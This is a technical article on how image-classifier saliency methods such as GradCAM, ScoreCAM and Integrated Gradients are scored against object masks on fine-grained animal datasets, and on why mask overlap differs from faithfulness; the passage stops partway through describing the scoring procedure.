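# Scoring saliency maps against object masks on CUB-200, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Stanford Dogs

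## Saliency maps, object masks and what faithfulness means

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a category, such as a species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do this through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, often many millions of them, are learned from labelled photographs, and nobody can tell by reading them why a photograph got its category. A saliency map is a common attempt to explain this. It gives each pixel an importance value for one image and one class, and people usually view it as a coloured layer on top of the photograph. Many methods produce such maps, and the maps often disagree, so researchers need a way to score them. One common way is to compare the map with an outline of the object drawn by a person.

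Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a gull standing on a rock as "western gull". One method's saliency map covers the whole bird, and another's covers only the beak. Which map better explains the classification?

Suppose one saliency map highlights a gull's beak and another highlights the whole bird. If the classifier still answers "western gull" with almost the same confidence when we grey out everything except the beak, but changes its answer when we grey out only the beak, then the beak map is right about this classifier. The other map includes many feathers that made no difference. The whole-bird map would still score higher against the object mask. The mask score can't reflect what this classifier used, because the mask is the same for any classifier.

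### Classifiers, maps and masks

A classifier for 200 species computes 200 raw scores called logits, one per species. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A convolutional network first produces feature maps, from which it computes the logits. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each location, and it is usually much coarser than the photograph. The network's architecture, such as ResNet-50, is called the backbone.

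The gradient of a logit measures how fast that logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) motivates its use with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x. The gradient is then the weights w. If the score is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.1), and brightening the first pixel raises the score thirty times as much as brightening the second by the same amount. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the photograph, and much of the variety among saliency methods comes from how they handle this limitation.

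A post-hoc method computes a saliency map from an already trained classifier without changing it. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025), which proposes a training method called S-IB, compares six of them on photographs of birds, pets and dogs: Saliency (the plain gradient), Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM. Different methods can produce very different maps. Nieradzik and colleagues ran a larger set of methods on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a general-purpose photo collection, and correlated the maps pixel by pixel. The average correlation between methods was 0.48 with a ResNet-50 and 0.22 with a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-tiny. Within each comparison, every method was applied to the same classifier and photographs, so the maps cannot all be good accounts of what the classifier does.

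An object mask is a human annotation that labels each pixel as object or background. A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around the object, so it also includes some background, and quite a lot if the object is, for example, a heron with its neck stretched out. An overlap score is any measure of agreement between a saliency map and a mask or box.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The disagreement over the gull illustrates a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. A saliency map is plausible to the extent that it highlights the regions where people expect the evidence to be, and faithful to the extent that it highlights the regions the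 classifier's output depends on.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will tend to convince people because the component learned to imitate convincing ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in some settings. For example, a judge who sees a sensible-looking reason alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may assume that the model based its prediction on that reason.

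Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with these explanations than without them because the nicer-looking ones go with the correct answers, even though the highlighted words played no part in the system's decisions.

They draw guidelines from this for testing faithfulness, and two bear directly on masks. The test should not rely on people's judgement of how good an explanation is, since people who could judge that would already understand the model and need no explanation. It should also not rely on labels that people provide as the right answer, because such labels reflect what people expect the model *should* do. An explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. If the classifier calls the gull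 an albatross because of the open sea behind it, a faithful map would mark the sea, but the object mask would still cover only the gull.

### What agreement with a mask is evidence of

An object mask is a label of this kind. Nieradzik and colleagues note that some papers on saliency methods use segmentation masks as a stand-in for the truth. They argue strongly against this, because it scores a map by the regions a network should base its decisions on, while the map is meant to show the regions the network does base them on. If a model relies mainly on the background, they write, the map should reveal this flaw.

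The argument involves three sets of pixels: the object, the pixels the output depends on, and the pixels the map marks. An overlap score compares the map with the object, while faithfulness concerns how well the map matches the pixels the output depends on. To infer faithfulness from a high overlap score, one needs to know separately that the output depends on more or less all of the object.

A made-up example shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the gull photograph has 10,000 pixels, of which the bird fills 3,000 and the beak 150. A map of the whole bird matches the mask perfectly. If the classifier uses only the beak, the faithful map covers 5% of the mask and scores badly. If the classifier uses only the rock, a faithful map shares no pixels with the mask, and the map of the whole bird still gets a perfect score.

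If experiments show that the classifier ignores the background, saliency on the background is an error that a mask can reveal. But scoring against the mask can't distinguish a faithful map that highlights the beak from an unfaithful one that highlights the tail, because both parts are inside the mask.

A map can also score well without involving the classifier. A person could trace the gull by hand, and a segmentation network, which learns to outline objects, can do it automatically. Biggs, Boyne and colleagues (2020), in *Who Left the Dogs Out?*, ran one such network, DeepLab v3+, on photographs of dogs and compared its outlines with masks from human annotators. The intersection over union (the area both mark divided by the area either marks) was 83.4%. Such an outline would look excellent as a saliency map for a breed classifier but carry no information about that classifier.

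A medical study shows this ambiguity in real data. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices for which radiologists had outlined the tumours. The standard network classified 94.87% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the most salient pixel of its GradCAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7.13% of cases. GradCAM may have put the evidence in the wrong place, or it may have correctly shown that the network was using other tissue. The second explanation is a real possibility because earlier work had shown that non-tumour information in these slices is enough to predict the tumour type. Akter and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right, and the radiologists' outlines could not have settled it.

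Overlap is a suitable measure for weakly supervised object localisation. Researchers train a network on image labels alone and then use its maps to find the object, so the object's position is by definition the right answer. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) scores bird localisation against bounding boxes for this purpose. The same score becomes misleading when people use it to measure how well a map explains a classifier.

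Masks remain attractive partly because faithfulness is hard to measure. Tests of a saliency map usually remove or reveal the pixels it ranks highest and record the classifier's confidence, as Insertion and Deletion do. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. Suppose the classifier needs to find both a yellow beak and pink legs to predict "western gull". Removing either one destroys the prediction, but a map with one importance value per pixel cannot show that the classifier needs both together. Removing pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so part of the change in confidence may occur because the image is unfamiliar.

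Jacovi and Goldberg call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses their definition of faithfulness, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

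### The three datasets

The evidence on overlap scores in the following sections comes mostly from three collections of animal photographs: CUB-200-2011, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Stanford Dogs. All three are fine-grained, meaning their classes are subdivisions of one familiar category, or of two in Oxford-IIIT Pet. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) remark in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that even expert bird watchers can barely tell some sparrow species apart by eye. In *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues give the example of the basset hound and the bloodhound, which have very similar faces but different colours. Dogs of a single breed also vary widely in age, pose and even colour.

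This makes the gull problem worse. A classifier that separates birds from lorries could use almost any part of the bird, but one that separates two sparrow species may need only a patch of the head. A faithful map for the sparrow classifier may therefore cover only a small fraction of the mask.

| | CUB-200-2011 | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 bird species | 25 dog and 12 cat breeds | 120 dog breeds |
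| Images | 11,788 | 7,349 | 20,580 |
| Training / test images | 5,994 / 5,794 | 3,680 / 3,669 | 12,000 / 8,580 |
| Bounding box | whole bird | head only | dog |
| Object mask | bird or background | animal, background or border | none at release |
| Other annotations | 15 part points, 312 attributes | species | none |

Wah and colleagues collected the **CUB-200-2011** photographs from Flickr and had crowd workers annotate them. Five workers clicked on each of 15 body parts, such as the beak, and the median of their clicks became the part's location. The 312 attributes are yes-or-no properties such as a particular belly colour. Their report does not mention masks, but masks for the dataset exist. *Unsupervised Foreground Extraction via Deep Region Competition* (2021) describes all 11,788 images as having high-quality masks, and *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision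 Models* (2023) trained a segmentation network on the masks that accompany the dataset. A researcher can therefore score the same map against a mask or a box, and can also check whether its peak lies near the beak. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the images also appear in ImageNet. Many backbones are pretrained on ImageNet, so a network may already have seen some of the test images.

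**Oxford-IIIT Pet.** The dataset's page, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, lists a breed label, a tight box around the animal's head and a pixel-level mask called a "trimap" for every image. Codesota's *Oxford-IIIT Pet Dataset* gives the trimap's three values as foreground, background and ignore, where "ignore" covers the border strip between the animal and its surroundings. Anyone who computes an overlap score has to decide what to do with that strip. The University of Waikato's *oxford pets* page distributes one version of the data with head boxes and another with boxes around the entire animal. The same map can get very different scores on the two, because a map that covers a whole cat fits the head box badly.

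**Stanford Dogs.** Khosla and colleagues took photographs and bounding boxes from ImageNet and released them with breed labels but no masks. (Their paper gives the number of images as over 22,000 in the text and 20,580 in a table. Later work uses the smaller number.) *Unsupervised Foreground Extraction via Deep Region Competition* used masks from Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network, and kept 5,024 images after discarding those with poor masks, among others. A score against such masks measures how well a saliency map agrees with another network's output.

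The human masks for Stanford Dogs come from StanfordExtra, which Biggs and colleagues built to reconstruct dogs in 3D. They sent each of the 20,580 images to three crowd workers, with the original box drawn in to show which dog to outline. They dropped any outline that disagreed too much with the others, then counted a pixel as dog if at least two of the remaining workers had marked it. A copy of the *StanfordExtra* README lists 12,000 labelled dogs. Biggs and colleagues used 8,476 in their experiments because they also removed dogs with most of their joints out of sight, so scores on that subset describe dogs in fairly full view.

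Overlap scores also depend on how much of the image the animal fills, because a map that spreads over most of the frame is penalised less when the animal is large. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) reports that half of the CUB bounding boxes cover more than 40% of the image, whereas half of the bird boxes in iNat2017, a collection of wildlife photographs, cover less than 7%. The birds themselves fill less of the image than their boxes do, but Wah and colleagues plot only box areas for CUB. Khosla and colleagues report no areas for the dogs. According to *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), the creators of Oxford-IIIT Pet dropped photographs in which the animal was not centred. A blob in the middle of the frame, drawn without reference to any classifier, should therefore score fairly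 well on that dataset.

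## How the six methods produce their maps

The six methods build their maps from forward and backward passes through the classifier. A forward pass runs the photograph through the network and produces the logits. A backward pass starts from the logit of the chosen class and computes gradients back through the layers to the pixels or an intermediate layer. The number of passes largely determines how long a map takes to compute.

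Most convolutional networks contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Guided Backpropagation differs from plain saliency only at these units. The CAM methods (GradCAM, GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM) also apply a ReLU to the finished map to remove negative values.

Plain saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients compute a separate value for every pixel, and neighbouring pixels often get very different values. The CAM methods compute a coarse grid of values and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, which gives smooth blobs. An object mask is usually one solid region, so blobs have a scoring advantage regardless of which parts of the photograph the classifier uses.

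### Plain saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat the network as if it were linear close to the photograph and use the gradient in place of the weights. A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and its saliency is the largest of them in magnitude. For the logit S of an image I:

M(i,j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i,j,c)|

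Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The map uses the gradient's absolute value, so a pixel that would raise the logit if it were brighter gets the same saliency as one that would lower it by the same amount. The method uses the logit rather than the probability because the probability of "western gull" can also rise when the logits of other gulls fall.

The gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so plain saliency gives the input no importance, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The same can happen with a beak in a bird photo if the classifier's response to it has already levelled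 off.

The resulting map is a scatter of bright dots. In the gull photograph, the bird covers 3,000 of the 10,000 pixels. Even if the 500 most salient pixels all lie on the bird, their intersection over union with the mask is only 500/3,000, or 17%.

Simonyan and colleagues expected their maps to capture perhaps only the most distinctive part of an object, so they added a segmentation step when they used the maps to find objects. They took pixels in the top 5% of saliency as examples of the object's colours and pixels in the bottom 30% as examples of background colours. The GraphCut algorithm then divided the photograph by colour, and they treated the largest connected piece as the object. Drawing boxes around these pieces gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image. That was a good result for a network trained without boxes, but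 it was partly due to GraphCut, which fills in the object from its colours without using the classifier.

### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which patterns activate units deep inside a network. Plain gradients gave them unclear pictures, so they changed the backward pass at the ReLU units. If z is the input to a ReLU and R the signal arriving from the layer above, the two rules are:

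- plain gradient: pass R if z > 0, otherwise pass 0
- Guided Backpropagation: pass R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0

At every ReLU layer, Guided Backpropagation discards the signals that would count against the chosen output, so they can't cancel the positive ones in lower layers. Suppose four units have inputs 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the signals from the layer above are −0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3. The plain gradient passes on −0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 0, 0, 0.4 and 0. Guided Backpropagation takes as much computation as plain saliency, and the user again decides how to combine the colour channels and whether to keep the signs.

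Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one, so it isn't guaranteed to describe how the output responds to small changes. The blind spot also remains, because a ReLU that is off for this photograph still blocks the signal.

Guided Backpropagation maps look much cleaner than plain gradients. They show sharp edges and texture, with dark gaps where the plumage is smooth, so they may match the outline of a solid mask well but miss much of its interior. They are better suited to small annotations. In *Soft-CAM*, Berens (2025) compared maps from several methods with lesions that clinicians had marked on retinal photographs, using patches of 33×33 pixels. Guided Backpropagation came first on the ResNet-50 when only the top three patches counted, which Berens attributes to the method's high resolution.

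Guided Backpropagation maps depend little on the class they are meant to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were nearly identical for a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat. They also showed people maps of images that contained exactly two annotated categories and asked which category each map depicted. People answered correctly 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, where guessing would give 50%. Multiplying the same maps by Grad-CAM maps raised the figure to 61.23%.

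Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLU units. Standard vision transformers instead use GELU units, which follow a smooth curve and let some negative values through, so on these networks the method produces the same map as plain saliency. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* reports results that seem to reflect this. The two methods' Insertion and Deletion scores are identical to three decimals on two transformers, ViT-Base and the image encoder of CLIP, but differ widely on a ResNet-50. One could extend the positive-only rule to GELU units, but that would be a new method, and anyone reporting it should say so.

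### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around the flat regions by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The user picks a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, usually a black image. The method then fades from the baseline to the photograph x in a straight line and averages the gradients on the way. For pixel i and network output F:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

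In the example with the flat region, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives 1, which equals the increase in the output.

In integrated gradients, the values of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. This property, called completeness, provides a check on the calculation, because a computer can only approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the pixel total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise adding steps if it is further off. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass.

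Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, a rule from economics, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The same problem arises with a classifier that needs both a yellow beak and pink legs.

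The choice of baseline affects how much saliency each colour gets. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient, so the product is zero wherever the distance is zero. With a black baseline, a crow's black feathers get no saliency, however much the classifier relies on them, while white feathers get the largest multiplier. Many programs shift and rescale a photograph's colours before feeding it to the network, which makes an image of zeros close to mid-grey instead of black. Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may therefore use different baseline colours, which would favour birds with different plumage.

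The values can be positive or negative, and users have to decide how to handle the signs. On a photograph of a diseased retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of the lesions and negative values inside. Taking absolute values makes a lesion solid, while keeping only the positive values makes it a ring, which overlaps badly with a filled-in annotation of the same lesion. Many evaluations also rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. If the values still have signs at that point, a pixel with no influence ends up somewhere in the middle of the scale rather than at 0.

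Like plain saliency, the map consists of scattered pixels, although the distance factor carries some of the photograph's own contrast into it. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring such maps by the share of saliency inside a box around the object, but decided against it. In one of their examples, a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, the map also marked the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction. They concluded that none of the empirical tests they could think of would distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the saliency method, so they argued from formal requirements instead.

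### GradCAM

GradCAM stops the backward pass at a layer of feature maps, normally the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its feature maps respond to recognisable things such as object parts but still record where they occur. For each feature map Aᵏ, the method averages the gradients of the logit y over the Z cells of the grid. This average becomes the weight of the feature map:

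αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative results set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

A small example has two 2×2 feature maps. Feature map 1 might respond to pale plumage and feature map 2 to rough rock.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Its gradients (mean 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
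| Feature map 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Its gradients (mean −0.2) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| After ReLU | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The plumage in the top row remains, and the rock at the bottom right disappears because it counts against the class.

Averaging the gradients can also produce a misleading map. Suppose the four gradients of feature map 1 were 0, 0, 1.2 and 0. Their mean would still be 0.3, so the saliency map would be the same, with its peak at the top left. But the logit would respond only to changes at the bottom left. GradCAM marks where an important pattern appears, even if the logit doesn't depend on it there.

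This error cannot occur on the last layer of a ResNet. The network averages each final feature map over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so all cells of a feature map have the same gradient. Before the ReLU, the cells of the saliency map therefore add up to the logit, apart from a constant. However, each last-layer cell has received information from a much larger area of the photograph than the square it covers, so evidence in the cell over the gull's wing may come partly from the rock.

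GradCAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its grid is coarse, with 14×14 cells for the older VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used and 7×7 for a ResNet at the usual input size of 224×224 pixels. Each of the ResNet's 49 cells covers 32×32 pixels, or about 2% of the photograph. The user enlarges the grid by interpolation, which smooths the transitions between cells.

The smallest area such a map can highlight is a soft blob larger than many gulls' beaks. If the classifier used only the beak, a perfectly placed blob would still cover most of the head, which would raise the mask score. The map can also miss thin parts. When Selvaraju and colleagues used GradCAM to train a segmentation network, it missed bicycles, probably because the grid was too coarse to capture them.

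The user can choose an earlier layer with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse as the layers got shallower. They also varied the formula and measured how often the resulting boxes failed to match the object. Removing the final ReLU raised this error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the guided rule in the backward pass lowered it slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps less specific to each class. This loss barely affects the box error on ImageNet, where most photographs contain objects of only one class, or on photographs of a single bird.

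Another of their experiments shows that a map can mark the right object without explaining the network's answer. They added imperceptible noise to the photograph of the boxer and the cat until the network answered "airliner" with more than 99.99% confidence. The GradCAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, although both classes now had probabilities below one in a quadrillion. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, which is fair if the goal is to find the animals. But the two maps would score well against masks without explaining why the network answered "airliner".

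To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how the network's score changed. They then compared these changes with each method's saliency maps on 2,510 images. GradCAM's maps agreed better with the score changes (rank correlation 0.254) than Guided Backpropagation's (0.168), but neither agreed closely.

### GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM

GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM keep GradCAM's weighted sum of feature maps and change how they compute the weights.

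In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) try to fix two problems they saw in GradCAM. It tends to miss some objects when an image contains several of the same class, and it often marks only part of a single object. They trace both problems to GradCAM's averaging of gradients over the grid. Suppose three feature maps, each with 80 cells, respond to different parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. GradCAM weights the maps 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small parts nearly vanish. GradCAM++ aims to weight all three equally.

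It does this with a separate coefficient for each cell, and it uses only positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aᵏᵢⱼ · ReLU(∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The general expression for the coefficient a involves second and third derivatives. Chattopadhyay and colleagues simplify it by setting Y = exp(S), where S is the logit. If the layers after the feature maps contain only linear and ReLU operations, the expression reduces to a = 1/(2 + g·ΣA), where g is the ordinary gradient of S at that cell and ΣA is the sum of the whole feature map. The method therefore needs just one backward pass, like GradCAM. Where g is positive, a pattern that fills much of the grid gets a smaller coefficient.

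In the 2×2 example, feature map 2 has no positive gradients, so GradCAM++ gives it a weight of zero. With only feature map 1 left, the top right cell rises from a third of the maximum to half. The rock no longer cancels any of the plumage, and the blob gets wider. GradCAM++ was designed to produce wider blobs, and they will often score better against a mask of the whole bird, but whether they are more faithful depends on the classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that agreement with boxes need not correlate with the factors behind the network's decision, and they also propose tests based on the network's confidence.

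Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, distrust gradients altogether. In one of their examples, GradCAM gave the largest of three weights to a feature map that marked an animal's head. When they kept only the region marked by each feature map, the head raised the class score least. ScoreCAM turns this comparison into a method:

1. Run the photograph through the network and collect the feature maps.
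2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by each enlarged map, which darkens everything the feature map does not mark.
4. Run every darkened photograph through the network and record the score Sₖ of the chosen class, minus the score of a baseline image.
5. Convert the scores to weights with a softmax, αₖ = exp(Sₖ)/Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ), and compute ReLU(ΣₖαₖAᵏ).

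The method needs no backward pass, but it runs a forward pass for every feature map. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps, so one saliency map takes over 2,000 forward passes, compared with roughly two passes for GradCAM.

Subtracting the same baseline score from every Sₖ leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the choice of baseline makes no difference in this version. All weights are positive, so no feature map can count against the class. The final ReLU then removes nothing, because feature maps that have passed through a ReLU contain no negative values. If the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The result is then close to a plain average of all feature maps, which shows where the network responds to anything at all. In a photograph of one bird against the sky, that will probably be the bird, whichever species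 the user asks about. Scores based on logits can produce much larger differences between the weights.

But using logits can make the map less specific to the target class. Wang and colleagues found that, in a photograph of a dog and a cat, maps weighted by logits highlighted both animals when the target class was "cat", while maps weighted by softmax scores highlighted only the cat. Anyone reporting a ScoreCAM result should therefore say whether the weights came from logits or softmax scores.

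Wang and colleagues blanked out half the pixels in each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs according to each saliency map and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. The average drop was 31.5% for ScoreCAM, 45.5% for GradCAM++ and 47.8% for GradCAM. ScoreCAM was likely to have some advantage because the test resembles the way it chooses its weights.

### What happens when the network knows nothing

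A saliency map can trace a bird either because the classifier uses the bird or because the method copies structure from the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a way to distinguish these cases in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that explains that learning should change.

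When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's learned weights, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, and they still outlined the object. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell quickly when the values were signed, but the maps of absolute values still looked like the object. This is because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, which leaves the image visible even when the gradients are noise.

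In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but cannot learn anything that holds for new ones. Integrated Gradients maps of these networks still showed the shape of a handwritten digit. They also found that maps of this kind closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in an image without any classifier.

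Their experiments did not include GradCAM++ or ScoreCAM. Wang and colleagues report that ScoreCAM passes the check.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the behaviour of Guided Backpropagation by analysing a small network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a randomly weighted output. A filter w responds to an image patch x if w·x > 0, meaning that it resembles the patch at least slightly. The backward pass adds up the responding filters, each multiplied by a signal from the output. In the plain gradient, these signals are equally often positive and negative, so the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, so it adds up many filters that each resemble the patch a little, and their sum resembles the patch. For filters drawn from a standard normal distribution,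 the average of w over all filters, counting those that don't respond as zero, is x/(‖x‖√(2π)), a rescaled copy of x.

Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery, which requires no training and does not depend on the class. Their experiments with the much larger VGG-16 matched the analysis. Guided Backpropagation produced recognisable images even when the weights were random. For a photograph of a bird on a plain background, a partial copy of the photograph consists mostly of bird, so it can match the mask without providing any information about the classifier.

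Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the randomisation tests. For example, a handwritten digit on an empty background leaves a method few other pixels to mark, so maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike even if the method responds to the network. They built simple artificial tasks to separate the effect of the task from that of the method, and found that some of the earlier conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the methods.

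Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raise different objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. The tests reward change, so a map of random noise, which changes completely every time, passes easily while explaining nothing. They also show that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers and the size of their activations unchanged. A channel that responds strongly to the bird will probably still contribute strongly to the output, even with random weights above it. Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is therefore correct, and a method should not lose points for it.

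I think these objections are good reasons not to rank methods by the test. A method can pass without being faithful, as the noise maps show, and one that fails moderately may still be faithful. The objections are a much weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, because Nie and colleagues' argument against it doesn't rest on comparing maps before and after randomisation.

### How researchers run and rank the methods now

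Studies still use all of these methods, mostly with settings close to the originals. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* runs Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and a zero baseline, computes GradCAM at the final layer, and rescales every map to between 0 and 1. It tests eleven methods, including four of the six discussed here, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The average rank in the table is taken over six scores, and lower is better.

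| | ResNet-50: Insertion | Deletion | Average rank | ViT-Base: Insertion | Deletion | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 0.187 | 0.086 | 9.50 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 8.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 3.83 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 8.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 5.67 | 0.404 | 0.143 | 5.17 |
| GradCAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 4.50 | 0.525 | 0.138 | 3.33 |

On the ResNet-50, GradCAM has the best Insertion score of all eleven methods and the worst Deletion score. The shape of its maps probably explains much of this. Revealing a blob gives the network a connected piece of the object, which it can recognise early. Removing scattered pixels damages the whole image, so methods that produce dots do better at Deletion. Insertion and Deletion can therefore favour one shape of map over another, even though neither uses a mask.

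Guided Backpropagation has the best average rank of the eleven methods on the ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base, where it amounts to plain saliency. Its success on the ResNet-50 seems to conflict with the randomisation results. Binder and colleagues had noticed a similar conflict between randomisation tests and tests that measure the network's output. The average rank deserves some caution because two of the six scores are identical throughout the ImageNet results, so the same values are counted twice. The order also changes with the images. On OrganCMNIST, a collection of medical scans, GradCAM ranks last of the eleven on a ResNet-50.

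Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and concluded that no single scale can rank them, because speed, resolution, localisation and faithfulness trade off against one another. Finer-CAM, one of the newer methods in their review, changes what the map explains rather than the weights. It explains why one class scores higher than a similar class, such as a second species of gull. A map of that difference may cover only a patch on the head or wing and therefore overlap far less of the mask.

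## How a map is scored against a mask

Reporting pixel accuracy, mIoU and mAP together goes back to work on vision transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches and pass information between the patches through weights called attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proposed a saliency method for these networks and compared it with older methods in two tests. The first removed pixels in order of saliency and recorded the classifier's accuracy. The second treated each saliency map as a predicted outline of the object and compared it with an object mask from ImageNet-Segmentation, an annotated subset of ImageNet with 4,276 photographs from 445 classes.

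They present the mask test as a more general version of the pointing game, an older test of only whether the most salient pixel lies on the object. Other researchers soon adopted it. *IA-RED$^2$* (2021) describes the task as predicting a precise mask of the object, which is a segmentation task, but uses the results to compare interpretability methods. *ConceptAttention* (2025) still shows its maps next to those of other methods on the same photographs. The S-IB paper reports the same three scores for birds, pets and dogs.

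### From a saliency map to a yes-or-no mask

The test has four steps:

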